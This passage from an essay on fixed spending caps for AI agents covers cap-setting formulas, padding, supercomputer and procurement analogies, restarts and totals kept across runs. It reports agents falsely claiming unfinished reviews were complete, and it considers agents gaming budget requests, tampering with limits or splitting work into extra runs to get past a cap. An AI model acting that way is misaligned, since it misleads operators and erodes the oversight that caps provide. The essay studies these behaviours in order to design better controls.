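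The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Kimi K3 first shortened its history at about 84% of a 128,000-token window when the prompt told models to wait until the window was 85% full, and at 29% without that instruction. With windows at least that large, removing the instruction left Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 points below their scores with automatic shortening, while the other two models showed no comparable change. Whoever sets a budget could give similar guidance, such as telling an agent to start its report when $1 remains. But models may not react to a fixed budget in exactly the same way, because an agent can free space in a context window by summarizing but can't refill the budget.

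### Skipped checks and false reports

Nobody seems to have measured whether agents skip checks as a visible budget runs down. The nearest evidence is Cognition's account of shortcuts, which comes from one company's experience with one model. The placebo experiment couldn't detect skipped checks because its software tested every repair automatically. Researchers could test this by letting coding agents choose when to run tests, then comparing how many they run with and without a visible countdown under the same cap.

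Researchers have measured how often agents falsely claim to have finished a task, but the agents had no budget. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files that fitted easily within their context windows. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

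*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their own abilities into cheaper software. One agent answered 49 questions out of millions and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. It had misread the size of the task, and with so many tokens left, a shortage can't explain the mistake.

Agents make false reports so often in unhurried work that a misleading report from an agent near its cap is weak evidence that the cap caused it. A countdown might make the problem worse, or it might give the agent an acceptable reason to admit that it hadn't finished. Either way, the operator shouldn't rely on the agent's word. The enforcer already handles the agent's tool requests, so it could attach a list of the files the agent opened to the agent's report.

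### Does it matter that the limit is fixed?

A model with $2 left may act differently if somebody might raise its limit, because it could gain by asking for more. Suppose the battery-recycling agent can either use its last $2 to write a rough report worth $30, or keep searching and ask for another $5. If the user agrees, the agent can produce a report worth $50, but if she refuses, it produces nothing. The agent doesn't pay the $5, so if it pursues the most valuable report, it would keep searching and ask whenever the chance of approval was above 60%. Under a fixed budget that chance is zero, so it should write the rough report now.

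The same reasoning applies to less obvious behaviour, such as spending freely at the start or stopping at a point where the user will find it hard to refuse more budget. A fixed budget removes the reward for all of these within the run, though a model might still gain by tampering with the limit. Fixing the budget makes a difference only if training has given the model such habits and the model acts on being told that nobody can raise the cap.

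A fixed limit could also make an agent's reports less honest. Admitting that work is unfinished gains the agent nothing during the run, whereas it might prompt a user who could add money to do so. The user still needs to know what is unfinished.

No published experiment appears to have tested either effect. The nearest result comes from an extra version of the placebo experiment, in which agents read a warning that exceeding the budget would end the attempt immediately. They succeeded in 54.3% of 138 runs, compared with 57.9% for the ordinary announcement, a difference that chance could easily produce. Neither group could ask for more budget, so the warning changed only how clearly the consequence was stated. Lamb and colleagues kept the total budget constant within each run and left mid-run changes to future work.

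A direct test would give two groups of agents the same cap, the same countdown and a tool for requesting more money. Researchers would tell one group in its prompt that the operator may approve requests, and the other that nobody can raise the cap until the run ends. They could then compare how much money each agent had left when it began writing, how many checks it ran and whether it acknowledged any gaps in its report. They would also need a third group with an unrelated sentence in its prompt, because adding such a sentence made a seven-point difference in the placebo experiment.

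## Setting the number in advance, and the tendency to pad it

Somebody has to choose the cap before the run begins, without knowing what the task will cost. A cap that is too low stops runs that were about to finish, while one that is too high lets a stuck agent waste more money and a misbehaving agent do more damage. The best cap balances these risks and is often several times what the task usually costs.

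### When the next dollar stops paying

Suppose a finished result is worth v dollars and a run has spent B dollars without finishing. Allowing one more dollar is worthwhile if v times the chance that the run finishes within that dollar is more than $1. The budget setter can do this calculation for every possible B before launch and set the cap at the point where another dollar stops being worthwhile.

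The chance has to be the one for a run that has not finished yet. As before, F(B) is the share of runs that finish within a budget of B. If f(B) is the rate at which that share grows with each extra dollar, the best cap satisfies

v × f(B) / (1 − F(B)) = 1.

This is the earlier formula for doubling a budget, applied to a single dollar.

In this example, a task is worth $100. Of every 100 runs, 95 would finish if nobody stopped them, at an average cost of $10. The other five are stuck and will never finish, but nobody watching can tell which ones they are. The costs of the 95 runs follow an exponential distribution, so a run that isn't stuck has about a 9.5% chance of finishing within the next dollar, however much it has already spent.

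Of 1,000 such runs, about 903 finish within the first $30 of spending. Of the 97 still going, 50 are stuck, so a given run has only a 4.6% chance of finishing with the next dollar. Since a result is worth $100, that chance is worth $4.60, and the run should continue. At $51, about six good runs remain alongside the 50 stuck ones. The next dollar then has about a 1% chance of producing a result, so it is worth about what it costs, and the cap should be set at $51.

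For any task of this kind, with a share p of runs that would finish at an average cost of μ, the best cap is

μ × ln( p(v − μ) / ((1 − p)μ) ),

which gives 10 × ln(171), or $51.40. The table compares it with other choices.

| Cap | Good runs stopped | Average spending per run | Average gain per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 36.8% | $6.51 | $53.55 |
| $25 | 8.2% | $9.97 | $77.23 |
| $51 | 0.6% | $11.99 | $82.43 |
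| $100 | Almost none | $14.50 | $80.50 |
| $500 | None | $34.50 | $60.50 |

The best cap is about five times the average cost of a finished run, and the $41 of headroom is justified. Cutting the cap to $10 because that is roughly the average cost would lose more than a third of the good runs. Any cap between $40 and $70 comes within about 50 cents of the best result. Large errors are worse on the low side, since halving the best cap loses nearly $5 a run, while doubling it loses about $2.

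If the result were worth ten times as much, $1,000 instead of $100, the best cap would rise only from $51 to $75, because nearly all the good runs have finished by then. If 20% of runs got stuck instead of 5%, the best cap would fall from $51 to $36. If none got stuck, it would always be worth spending another dollar on a run that was still going, so the setter would have no financial reason for a cap.

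The same calculation can include other costs. If a stopped run needs cleaning up, as in the price migration, the setter should add the cost of the clean-up and delay to v. Losses of $1,800 would raise the cap to about $82. If each dollar the agent spends also exposes other people to a dollar's worth of risk, the next dollar spent has to be worth $2, and the cap falls to $43. An enforcer that reserves money for each call will stop the run slightly short of the cap, so the setter should add the size of one reservation to the cap.

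The rule works as stated only if the chance of finishing falls as the run goes on. Many tasks can't be finished in their first few dollars, and a setter who applied the rule literally would refuse to start them. For those tasks, she needs to compare the total gain at each possible cap, v × F(B) minus the average spending, and choose the cap with the largest gain.

### How much the cost of a task varies

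In the example's exponential distribution, half of good runs cost less than $7, but the most expensive 1% cost more than $46. How spread out real costs are depends on how much the setter already knows about the task.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on eight models on 500 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. Each agent attempted each problem four times, and the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The thirtyfold difference that Elastic quoted was the most extreme case.

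Token use varied much more between problems than between repeated attempts at the same problem. On average, the problem that used the most tokens took about seven million more than the one that used the fewest. Experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer were a poor guide to how many tokens an agent would use. Of the problems that experts thought would take over an hour, 11% used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

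Spending more on the same problem improved accuracy only slightly. When attempts at a problem were ranked by spending, the second-lowest succeeded a little more often than the lowest, and the two highest did no better than the second-lowest. In the high-spending attempts, agents more often reopened and re-edited files. Agents also tended to spend more on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. This is consistent with some runs getting stuck and spending until something stops them.

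Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the variation between attempts more precisely by running one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times. He gave it five problems from the same test, each described in 12 ways, at three levels of reasoning effort, and repeated every combination 15 times. The cost of these repeats had a typical spread of 1.34, meaning that about two-thirds of runs cost between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and the typical amount multiplied by 1.34. For a task that typically costs $10, that range is roughly $7.50 to $13.40. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' figure, because with a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest.

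A task this predictable needs much less headroom. Suppose the result is still worth $100, 5% of runs still get stuck, and the typical good run still costs $10, but the spread is 1.34 and the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve. The best cap is about $24. A $51 cap, which is right for the less predictable task, would include $27 of padding here. In practice, the cap should probably be a little above $24, because a bell curve that narrow would essentially never produce a thirtyfold difference.

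Headroom that is sensible for a new task can be excessive for one that the person setting the budget has already watched the agent do 200 times.

The setter's knowledge can also go out of date. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews research on token spending, reports that the cost of completing the same software feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold depending on the software around the model. Smékal found that cutting a full task description down to a short user story raised costs by about 30% on average, and by 13% to 115% on individual problems. A cap based on careful descriptions may therefore stop too many runs when colleagues write vague, one-sentence ones.

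Smékal began with a limit of 60 turns, which stopped 112 runs, disproportionately those with sparse descriptions. When he ran them again with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished. Nearly all of the stopped runs had only needed more turns, but someone who saw only the first results might have concluded that about 4% of runs were hopelessly stuck. Runs under a cap can't show what would have happened above it, so whoever sets the limit needs at least some runs with a much looser one.

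### Starting from the 99th percentile

Anthropic advises customers choosing a task budget to run a representative set of tasks without one, record how many tokens each task uses, start with the 99th percentile, and then test higher and lower numbers. Although a task budget is only advisory, the same starting point is reasonable for a fixed cap, with a few changes.

In the $100 example, the 99th percentile of the runs that finish is $46, close to the best cap of $51. But the best cap depends on what the result is worth, and the percentile does not. If the result is worth $20, the best cap is $29, around the 95th percentile. If it is worth $1,000, the best cap is $75, above the 99.9th percentile. The best cap equals the 99th percentile when the result is worth about $63.

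The measurements should also leave out runs that never finished. If 5% of runs get stuck, the 99th percentile of all runs is the cost of a stuck one, which depends only on when somebody stopped it. Someone who included those runs might set a cap of several hundred dollars and think it was based on data.

A small sample won't show the 99th percentile either. With 20 finished runs, there is an 82% chance that all of them cost less than the 99th percentile. Several hundred runs would give a decent estimate, but few people have run one task that many times before they need a cap. Someone with only 20 runs would do better to take the highest cost observed and add a margin, because a cap that is somewhat too high loses less than one that is too low by the same amount.

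### Why people ask for too much

To choose the best cap, a person has to care about setting it too high as well as too low. Employees often have little reason to worry about setting it too high. If a run stops early, the employee has to explain the delay or do the work herself, but if an agent wastes $200 on the company's account, the loss goes unnoticed in a large monthly bill.

Suppose she gets the full benefit of the $100 result but her team pays only 10 cents of each dollar the agent spends. The next-dollar rule then implies that she should want the run to continue until the next dollar is worth only 10 cents, which happens at $75. If her team pays one cent of each dollar, the figure rises to about $99. If it pays nothing, no cap is too high for her, so she may as well request the highest one allowed.

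The financial cost of padding depends on how much is added. A $75 cap costs the company only about 75 cents more per run than the best cap, but a $500 cap costs $22 more, because one run in 20 gets stuck and spends the whole amount. Padding also makes the cap less effective at preventing harm. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the AI Security Institute's test network cost $168. A $75 cap would have prevented it, and a $500 cap would have covered two such attacks.

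The employee may be acting in good faith. Her manager may have told her that unfinished work is unacceptable, and perhaps nobody told her what a stuck agent costs. She might also ask for $500 because she has no idea what the task needs. Each explanation needs a different remedy, since charging people for padding won't help those who are guessing.

### What happens on shared computers

Nobody seems to have published figures on the caps people choose for AI agents. But users of shared supercomputers have made very similar choices for decades, and the machines have recorded those choices.

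A scientist who submits a job to a supercomputer has to set a time limit, and the system kills the job if it is still running when the limit is reached. The scheduling software also fills gaps between large jobs with small ones that will finish before the next large job is due. This is called backfilling, and it gives scientists a reason not to ask for too much time, because a job with a shorter limit is more likely to fit into a gap and start early. The system's designers expected the risk of a killed job and the chance of an earlier start to produce accurate requests.

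*Machine Learning-Based Runtime Prediction and Energy Optimization for HPC Job Scheduling* examines 7.3 million completed jobs on Eagle, a supercomputer at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The median job used 6.7% of the time its owner had requested. The median running time was 10.6 minutes, and the median request was four hours.

Such low use doesn't prove that owners padded their limits heavily. With the best cap in the $100 example, the median run spends about $7.50 of its $51, or 15%, so even a perfectly chosen limit for an unpredictable task usually leaves most of the allowance unused. Jobs that crash soon after starting also lower the median, however well the owner chose the limit. Eagle's 6.7% is well below 15%, so some padding is likely, but the gap to explain is much smaller than the one between 6.7% and 100%.

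Older machines show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Tang, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Job scheduling with adjusted runtime estimates on production supercomputers*, studied 275,858 jobs on Intrepid, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Half of the jobs used less than 50% of the requested time, and 28% used less than 20%. Tang and colleagues also cite an analysis of four other sets of records, in which 50% to 60% of jobs used less than 20% of the requested time.

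Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2005), in *Modeling User Runtime Estimates*, found that about 20 values, such as ten minutes or one hour, accounted for 90% of the run times users requested for their jobs, and that half the jobs used just five values. The longest time allowed was always popular. At the Cornell Theory Center, 24% of jobs requested the maximum of 18 hours. Tsafrir and colleagues think users probably choose the maximum because they don't know how long a job will take and want to "play it safe" when the system kills jobs that run over.

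Intrepid's records suggest that a large part of the problem is that users don't know how long their jobs will take. About 12% of jobs used almost exactly the time requested, and the system killed most of those at the limit. Few jobs would reach the limit if users knew roughly how long they would take and added a generous margin, but many users requested far too much time and others requested too little.

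In *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) tried to separate the two explanations directly. They asked supercomputer users for estimates with no threat that the system would kill their jobs, so users no longer needed to pad, and offered a reward for accuracy. About half the users gave a better estimate, but average accuracy did not improve much.

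Removing the reason to pad left most of the error in place, which is evidence that padding doesn't explain most of it. Padding may still be common, because half the users gave better estimates once they had no reason to pad. Some of the others may have repeated their usual number out of habit, which would look the same as not knowing a better one. People launching agents probably know even less about what their tasks will need, because supercomputer users tend to submit very similar jobs repeatedly.

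### Google's Autopilot

If ignorance is a large part of the problem, software with access to past records should be able to choose better limits than people do. Google was using such software widely by 2020. Google's engineers had to limit the memory and processor capacity that each program could use. A program that exceeded its limit might slow down or stop, so the engineers tended to ask for too much, which wasted a great deal of capacity across the company's data centres.

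*Autopilot* (Findeisen, Świderski and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets these limits from records of a program's past usage. Programs under Autopilot left 23% of their allowance unused, compared with 46% for programs with manual limits. Even with less headroom, Autopilot cut the number of programs severely affected by running out of memory to a tenth. Programs under Autopilot came to account for more than 48% of Google's resource use, although persuading people to adopt it took considerable effort.

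The improvement in both figures suggests that the manual limits were often wrong, too high for some programs and too low for others, so adjusting them could reduce both waste and failures. However, the programs that engineers left under manual control may have differed from the rest, so Autopilot may not explain the whole gap between 46% and 23%.

The only part of Autopilot's method that applies to fixed budgets is the use of past records to forecast the next run. Autopilot also adjusts limits while a program is running, so it can start with little headroom and add more when use begins to climb. A fixed budget can't be raised during the run, so it has to start with enough headroom for the whole run.

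### Forecasting a run from earlier ones

Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2007), in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, predicted how long each job on a shared computer would run by averaging the runtimes of the same user's last two jobs. This simple forecast improved significantly on the users' own estimates, and recent jobs were a better guide than similar but older ones.

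But a good forecast works badly as a cap. Tsafrir and colleagues describe an earlier test of a deliberately cautious forecast that added one and a half standard deviations to the average running time of a user's previous similar jobs. About 20% of jobs still ran longer, and a system that used the forecast as a limit would have killed them. If running times had followed a bell curve, only about 7% would have run longer.

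Their solution kept two numbers. The scheduler used the forecast to plan, and the system killed a job only when it reached the user's own limit. Commercial software has adopted similar arrangements. *Estimated runtime and runtime limits*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), describes a scheduler that accepts an estimate for planning and enforces a separate limit. *Evaluating the Impact of Soft Walltimes on Job Scheduling Performance* (Klusáček and Chlumský, 2019) studies another scheduler, which lets administrators refine users' estimates without changing when it kills their jobs.

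An agent's budget could work the same way. Whoever sets it might record an expected cost of about $10 and a cap of $51. The finance department could plan around the expected cost, while the enforcer would act only on the cap. Recording both removes one reason to argue about padding, because a manager would no longer read the $51 cap as a claim that the task will cost $51.

Forecasts also get worse as circumstances change. In the Eagle study, the best method explained 60% of the variation in running times on randomly chosen jobs. When the researchers trained the methods on jobs from before 2022 and tested them on later ones, as real use would require, none explained more than 23%. Even so, the original requests were so excessive that adding a 200% safety margin to these weak forecasts would still have cut unused reservations by 64.8%. Agents change faster than scientific software, so forecasts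 for them will probably become outdated sooner.

An agent's token use is hardest to predict before the run begins. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a forecasting system on recorded runs by six models and compared it with the strongest alternative for each combination of model and task. Its average error was 2.2% larger than the alternative's before a run, but 27.8% smaller after the agent had made some calls. On programming problems with GPT-5.4, the average error fell from 144,000 tokens at launch to 80,000 during the run.

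Someone setting a fixed cap has only the weaker forecast. Ouyang and colleagues also produced ranges meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, but at launch they contained it only 82% of the time. Someone who set the cap at the top of the range would therefore stop more runs than expected. When the researchers replayed recorded runs, a policy that used the forecasts to control budgets needed 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget to complete the same share of runs. This is one estimate of how much is lost by choosing the number at the start, although a replay can't show how agents or their users would have reacted.

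An agent's own estimate is an unreliable basis for a budget. Bai and colleagues let agents inspect each programming problem and predict their own token use. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and were usually too low. Two of the older models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task itself. Agents' time estimates, by contrast, tend to be too high. Monperrus observes in *coding agents sense of time* that coding agents estimate how long a task would take a person, then finish it ten to a thousand times faster. He cites a chatbot feature that Claude estimated at three to four weeks and that took one day. An agent that chose its own limits might therefore set its cost cap too low and its time cap far too high.

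### Small trial runs

A short trial gives a much better forecast than reasoning about the task in advance. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new programming problem from the other four he had studied, the typical error was 161%. A single trial run on the new problem, with a full description and the lowest reasoning effort, cost 11 cents and reduced the typical error to 36%. Ten trials reduced it only to 25%.

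After one trial, Smékal had to multiply his forecasts by 1.9 for them to cover the true cost in 90% of cases. That multiplier applies to the average cost of each combination of description and effort, and individual runs vary around that average. If the forecast errors and the variation between runs both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a cap would have to be about 2.1 times the forecast to cover 90% of individual runs and 3.9 times to cover 99%. Covering 99% of runs with a $10 forecast would therefore require a cap of about $39, which is closer to the $51 in the example than to the $24 for a thoroughly familiar task.

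If a trial completes the task, the task no longer needs a cap, so trials make sense mainly for work that somebody will repeat, such as a weekly report, or work that splits into similar parts. Before an agent summarises 40 papers, for example, it could summarise three. The setter could then divide the cost by three, multiply by 40 and add a margin. This works less well for the battery-recycling comparison, because one country's rules may be far harder to find than another's and each step costs more as the run goes on.

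### Charging for the cap

If employees ask for too much because the company pays, the simplest remedy is to charge each team for what its agents actually spend. The employee in the $100 example then faces the full cost of every extra dollar, so her own best choice becomes $51, and nobody has to calculate it for her.

Charging for spending doesn't cover the other risks of a high cap, such as harm to outsiders, so a company could charge for the cap itself, even if the agent doesn't use it. The rate has to be low, because a charge of one dollar per dollar of cap would lead her to choose a cap of about $22.50, which would stop more than 10% of good runs and cost the company about $7 a run. If the company paid for all the spending and charged only for the cap, the right rate would be about 5.6 cents per dollar, or $2.86 for a $51 cap. This rate equals the chance that a run will reach the cap,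 since that is how likely the company is to pay for the cap's last dollar. Any charge for outside risks would be added to it.

There isn't strong evidence that penalizing padding reduces it. Backfilling already makes supercomputer users wait longer when they pad their requests, and they pad them anyway. Lee and colleagues point out that many users may not know that shorter requests benefit them. But their experiment offered a direct reward for accuracy, and average accuracy barely improved. A penalty can discourage deliberate padding and may encourage people to look up how much similar runs used, but it doesn't give them information they have no way of finding.

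Rewarding accuracy directly can also backfire. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2020) warn that people may respond by inflating their estimates of a project's duration and then dragging out the work to match. An employee could do this very easily with an agent. If she had asked for $50 and spent $10, she could tell the agent to keep polishing the work until the total was closer to $50. A charge on spending removes this temptation, because she would be paying for the extra $40.

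### Reviewing headroom and limiting requests

A company can also check which of its past caps were too high. The information is easy to collect. Adaptive Computing's *Enhancing Wallclock Limit Estimates* describes a command that any supercomputer user can run to see how accurate their past time requests were.

The review should cover many runs at once. Even when a cap is perfectly chosen, most runs will use less than half of it. If a manager questions every one of those runs, employees will learn either to ask for too little or to waste the remainder. A better sign of padding is a cap far above the cost of the most expensive successful run in a long series. If 200 runs of a weekly report have finished and none cost more than $18, the manager should ask why the cap is $51. The review should also look for caps that are too low by checking how many stopped runs finished when rerun with a larger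 budget.

A team that wanted a higher cap could manipulate automatic suggestions based on past runs by first running a few wasteful agents. Tang and colleagues faced the same problem when they adjusted supercomputer users' requests, and never used less than a month of past jobs. They also let every job run up to the user's own limit, so an adjustment that was too low did not kill any jobs.

Of these measures, only a ceiling on the caps employees may choose works when they neither know nor care what a task should cost. If the ceiling is $100, nobody can accidentally launch an agent with a $500 cap. But a ceiling can also lead people to request the maximum. In the Cornell records, nearly a quarter of jobs asked for the full 18 hours, and a company whose form accepts anything up to $100 should expect many $100 caps.

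Separate ceilings for different kinds of task therefore help, such as $10 for routine lookups, $50 for research and $200 for long programming jobs, with a colleague's approval required for anything higher. The colleague has to decide before launch, so the budget is still fixed. Offering only a few preset amounts loses little, because people choose round numbers anyway and a cap slightly above or below the best one works almost as well. The form's default should not be the ceiling. It could be the cost of similar past runs plus headroom based on how much those costs varied, so that anyone who wants more has to type in a larger number.

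## Splitting, chaining and restarting tasks

A $100 ceiling on every cap doesn't stop a company from spending $1,000 on one task, because an employee can launch ten runs. If each run has a cap of B, then n runs can spend up to

n × B

without any run exceeding its cap. A fixed budget therefore limits the cost of a task only if something also limits the number of runs.

In the earlier literature search, an agent had to summarise 40 papers at 25 cents each, but its $7.50 cap covered only 30. A user could finish the task by splitting it into separate runs, such as two runs of 20 papers for $5 each. Chaining means that each run continues from the last one's saved work, so a second run would keep the first 30 summaries and write the other ten. Restarting means repeating the same attempt from the beginning, perhaps because the agent spent the first run's budget searching the wrong database.

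| | The user | Scheduling software | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Gives each country its own run | Starts one run for each file in a folder | Launches separate runs for parts of its task |
| Chaining | Asks a new run to carry on from saved notes | Resumes from a checkpoint after a crash | Schedules a later run to finish the work |
| Restarting | Submits the same request again | Retries a failed job | Launches a fresh copy of its task |

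Most splitting, chaining and restarting is innocent. Splitting often saves money, as it does with sub-agents. At the earlier prices, two runs of 28 steps cost $5.29 together, compared with $10 for one run of 56. Checkpoints exist so that people can chain runs, and it is reasonable to restart a job that failed because a website was down. But whoever set the $7.50 cap may have believed it limited the total cost of the search.

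Extra runs also weaken a cap's protection against harm, and chaining weakens it most. A $75 cap would stop a single run from completing a network attack that typically costs GPT-6.2 Astra $168, but three chained runs could spend $225, which is enough to complete it. Three attempts from scratch would succeed only if one of them finished within $75.

### Counters that start again

A user can give a model a new budget without meaning to. Anthropic's advisory task budgets restart with each new user message, so typing "Continue." after the model has run out gives it another budget. For now, any earlier history still in the model's context also counts against the new budget, so the model can't use all of it for new work.

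Tokens the model has used can also go uncounted when software shortens the conversation. If Anthropic's servers summarise the history partway through a turn, they still count the earlier tokens. But if the customer's software summarises it, the servers have no record of the earlier use, so the customer has to report how many tokens are left, such as 83,000 after using 45,000 of 128,000.

Automatic retries have a similar effect. Temporal makes software that keeps long business processes going after crashes, and its *Detecting Workflow failures* describes two time limits. The run timeout applies to one attempt and starts again with each retry. With a run timeout of one hour, a job can fail four times after 50 minutes of work, for a total of three hours and 20 minutes, without reaching the limit. The execution timeout covers all the attempts, but it is infinite unless a developer sets it. Temporal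 generally advises against setting these limits, because its processes are meant to survive long delays. That advice makes sense for an order waiting on a warehouse, but less sense for an agent whose operator pays for each token.

Docker counts spending across every message in a session, because a 50-cent cap that reset with each message would not limit the session's total. Each new session still gets a new budget. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* describes a tool that can limit model calls per run and per thread, a saved conversation that several runs may share. LangChain's example allows five calls per run and ten per thread, so two runs that use all their calls exhaust the thread's limit. Both limits are off by default.

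### When a fresh start is cheaper

Banning restarts would be a mistake, because restarting is sometimes the fastest way to finish. In 1993, the computer scientists Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied procedures that always succeed eventually but take a random amount of time. They proved that if the distribution of running times is known, the best plan is to stop every attempt at the same fixed cutoff and start again.

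Suppose an agent has to find an old statistic. Half the runs try the right archive first and finish for $4, while the rest wander and finish for $40. Without a cutoff, the average cost is $22. With a $4 cutoff and fresh starts, half the attempts succeed, so the agent needs two on average and the cost falls to $8. In general, the expected cost is

A(B) / F(B),

where A(B) is the average spending of one run with a cap of B, and F(B) is again the share of runs that finish within it. A $3 cutoff would never produce the statistic, and a $20 cutoff would raise the average cost to $24, which is worse than not restarting.

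The same idea helps when the whole task has a firm limit. With $20 in total, a single run finds the statistic half the time, while at least one of five runs capped at $4 each finds it 31 times out of 32.

Restarts have saved time in other kinds of computing. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) measured how long small neural networks took to train on a medical database. Restarting after 418 passes through the data would have cut expected training time by 40%, and many other cutoffs would also have saved time.

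People often don't know the distribution of running times in advance. For this case, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed varying the cutoff in the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, which makes short attempts often and long ones occasionally. If the best possible plan takes an expected time of T, this one takes at most a constant multiple of T × log T. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts to planning a robot's movements, notes that no method can do better in the worst case. With a unit of $5, the first seven attempts could cost $60 in total, although none would cost more than $20.

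Restarting helps most when running times have a long tail, meaning that the longer an attempt has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarting at some cutoff helps for practically every such distribution. But a badly chosen cutoff can be much worse than never restarting, according to *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017). Smékal's coding runs had a typical spread of only 1.34. For a $10 task with that spread and no stuck runs, stopping each run at $10 and starting again would raise the average cost from about $10.40 to $18. The theorem still applies if the costs follow the bell curve used earlier, but the cutoff that helps is so high that practically no run would reach it.

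The calculation also assumes that a slow run was unlucky, and that the next one has the same chance of success as any other. Sometimes a run is slow because the task is hard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four coding agents on bugs that required changes in several places, and found that failed repairs cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones. This doesn't show that stopping early and restarting would help, because hard bugs produce more failures and the comparison therefore mixes unlucky runs with difficult tasks. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight models failed than on the problems they all solved. Restarting on the failed problems would probably have wasted more tokens, since none of the models had solved them.

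For the $100 task from the last section, five runs in a hundred got stuck, and the best cap was $51. Suppose a run reaches that cap. If runs get stuck by bad luck, a fresh run is worth $82 on average, the same as the first. If some tasks always get stuck, there is a 90% chance that this is one of them, and a fresh run loses about $36 on average. The user should therefore try again unless she is more than about 70% sure that getting stuck depends on the task rather than on luck.

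A second stop should change her mind. It is about 16 times as likely if the task is at fault as if it is not, so a user who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 94% sure that the task is at fault. Before a third attempt, she needs a new reason to expect success, such as a better description of the task or a different model.

### Thresholds in procurement and banking

Other fields have long dealt with people splitting something large into parts that each fall below a limit. In US government purchasing, officials can award smaller contracts using informal quotations, while larger ones need a formal evaluation plan and scored proposals. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* (2025) forbids officials to break a large requirement into smaller purchases "merely to" qualify for the simpler procedure. A rewritten version of the rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's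 *FAR Overhaul*, keeps that test. The test allows an office to buy desks in March and chairs in June for unrelated reasons.

Officials respond to the threshold. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2022) shows that contracts piled up just below $100,000 while that was the limit, a pattern economists call bunching, and moved to just below $150,000 after the government raised the limit for the 2011 fiscal year. Carril estimates that the number of contracts that left the range below $100,000 was nearly ten times the number in an average $1,000 band.

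Carril found little sign that officials were splitting purchases to stay under the limit. The bunching looked almost the same among offices that had made only one purchase from a given supplier that year, and among those that had bought a given product only once. The higher threshold also added about 4,000 contracts a year, whereas it should have reduced the number if offices had been splitting purchases and no longer needed to. Offices seem mostly to have trimmed purchases to fit the limit or given up on larger ones. Purchases split across several suppliers and product codes could have gone undetected in the first two comparisons, but they would probably have affected the number of contracts.

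A company with a $200 ceiling on agents' caps should therefore expect many requests for exactly $200, and shouldn't treat them as evidence of splitting. It could apply Carril's test by looking at employees who launched only one run that month. If many of them also requested exactly $200, splitting isn't the main explanation.

In 2006, the Czech Republic began allowing public bodies to choose which companies to invite to bid on contracts below new thresholds. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then bunched just below those thresholds. In an earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), they reported that the number of contracts within about $12,500 below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. Companies with untraceable owners became three times as likely to win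 a contract just below the threshold.

Banking law combines a mechanical rule with one about purpose. American banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a business day, adding together those they know one person has made. Breaking up cash deposits to avoid the report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money is legal. But a shopkeeper may make small deposits every evening because she doesn't want cash on the premises. In 2019, Congress limited the tax agency's power to seize money in structuring cases to money that came from crime or that somebody had structured to hide another crime.

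An enforcer for AI agents can easily copy the daily total, but the rule about purpose is much harder to copy because the enforcer would have to judge why someone launched a second run.

### Keeping totals across runs

A limit on each person's total spending over a period requires no such judgement. Suppose an employee runs the $100 task 20 times a month with a cap of $51 per run. If every run reached its cap, she would spend $1,020. But the average run costs about $12, so her monthly bill averages about $240 and would pass $400 in fewer than one month in a hundred. A monthly limit of $400 would cut the most she could spend by more than half and almost never stop good work. The limit can be this low because cheap runs offset expensive ones.

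But such a limit is crude. One bad task can use up the money for all the others, two people working on one task have $800 between them, and the total resets on the first of the month. The software also has to identify who is spending. Traefik's *Token Rate Limit & Quota* describes a gateway that can group requests by network address, by a label attached to each one, or by a rule the operator writes. Everyone in an office may share one network address, so if the limit is based on that address, one runaway agent could block dozens of people.

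A total budget for each task comes closer to what the budget setter wants. Every run carries the task's ID. When a run starts, the enforcer reserves the run's full cap from the task's total, and it later returns what the run didn't use. If the total is $100 and a run capped at $51 is still going, the enforcer would refuse to start another with the same cap. Temporal already gives each attempt its own ID and all the attempts in one execution a shared ID. But a task total fails if the user can create a new task ID, which she might do without thinking because she considers her follow-up question a new task.

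Software can assign some of these IDs by recording which run started which. Linux made a similar change. Its limit on processor time, described earlier, applies to each process separately, but it later added control groups, which can limit the memory and number of processes for a whole group of programs. A new program starts in the same group as the program that launched it and can't leave without permission. This works well because the kernel starts every program, so it can always track where each one came from.

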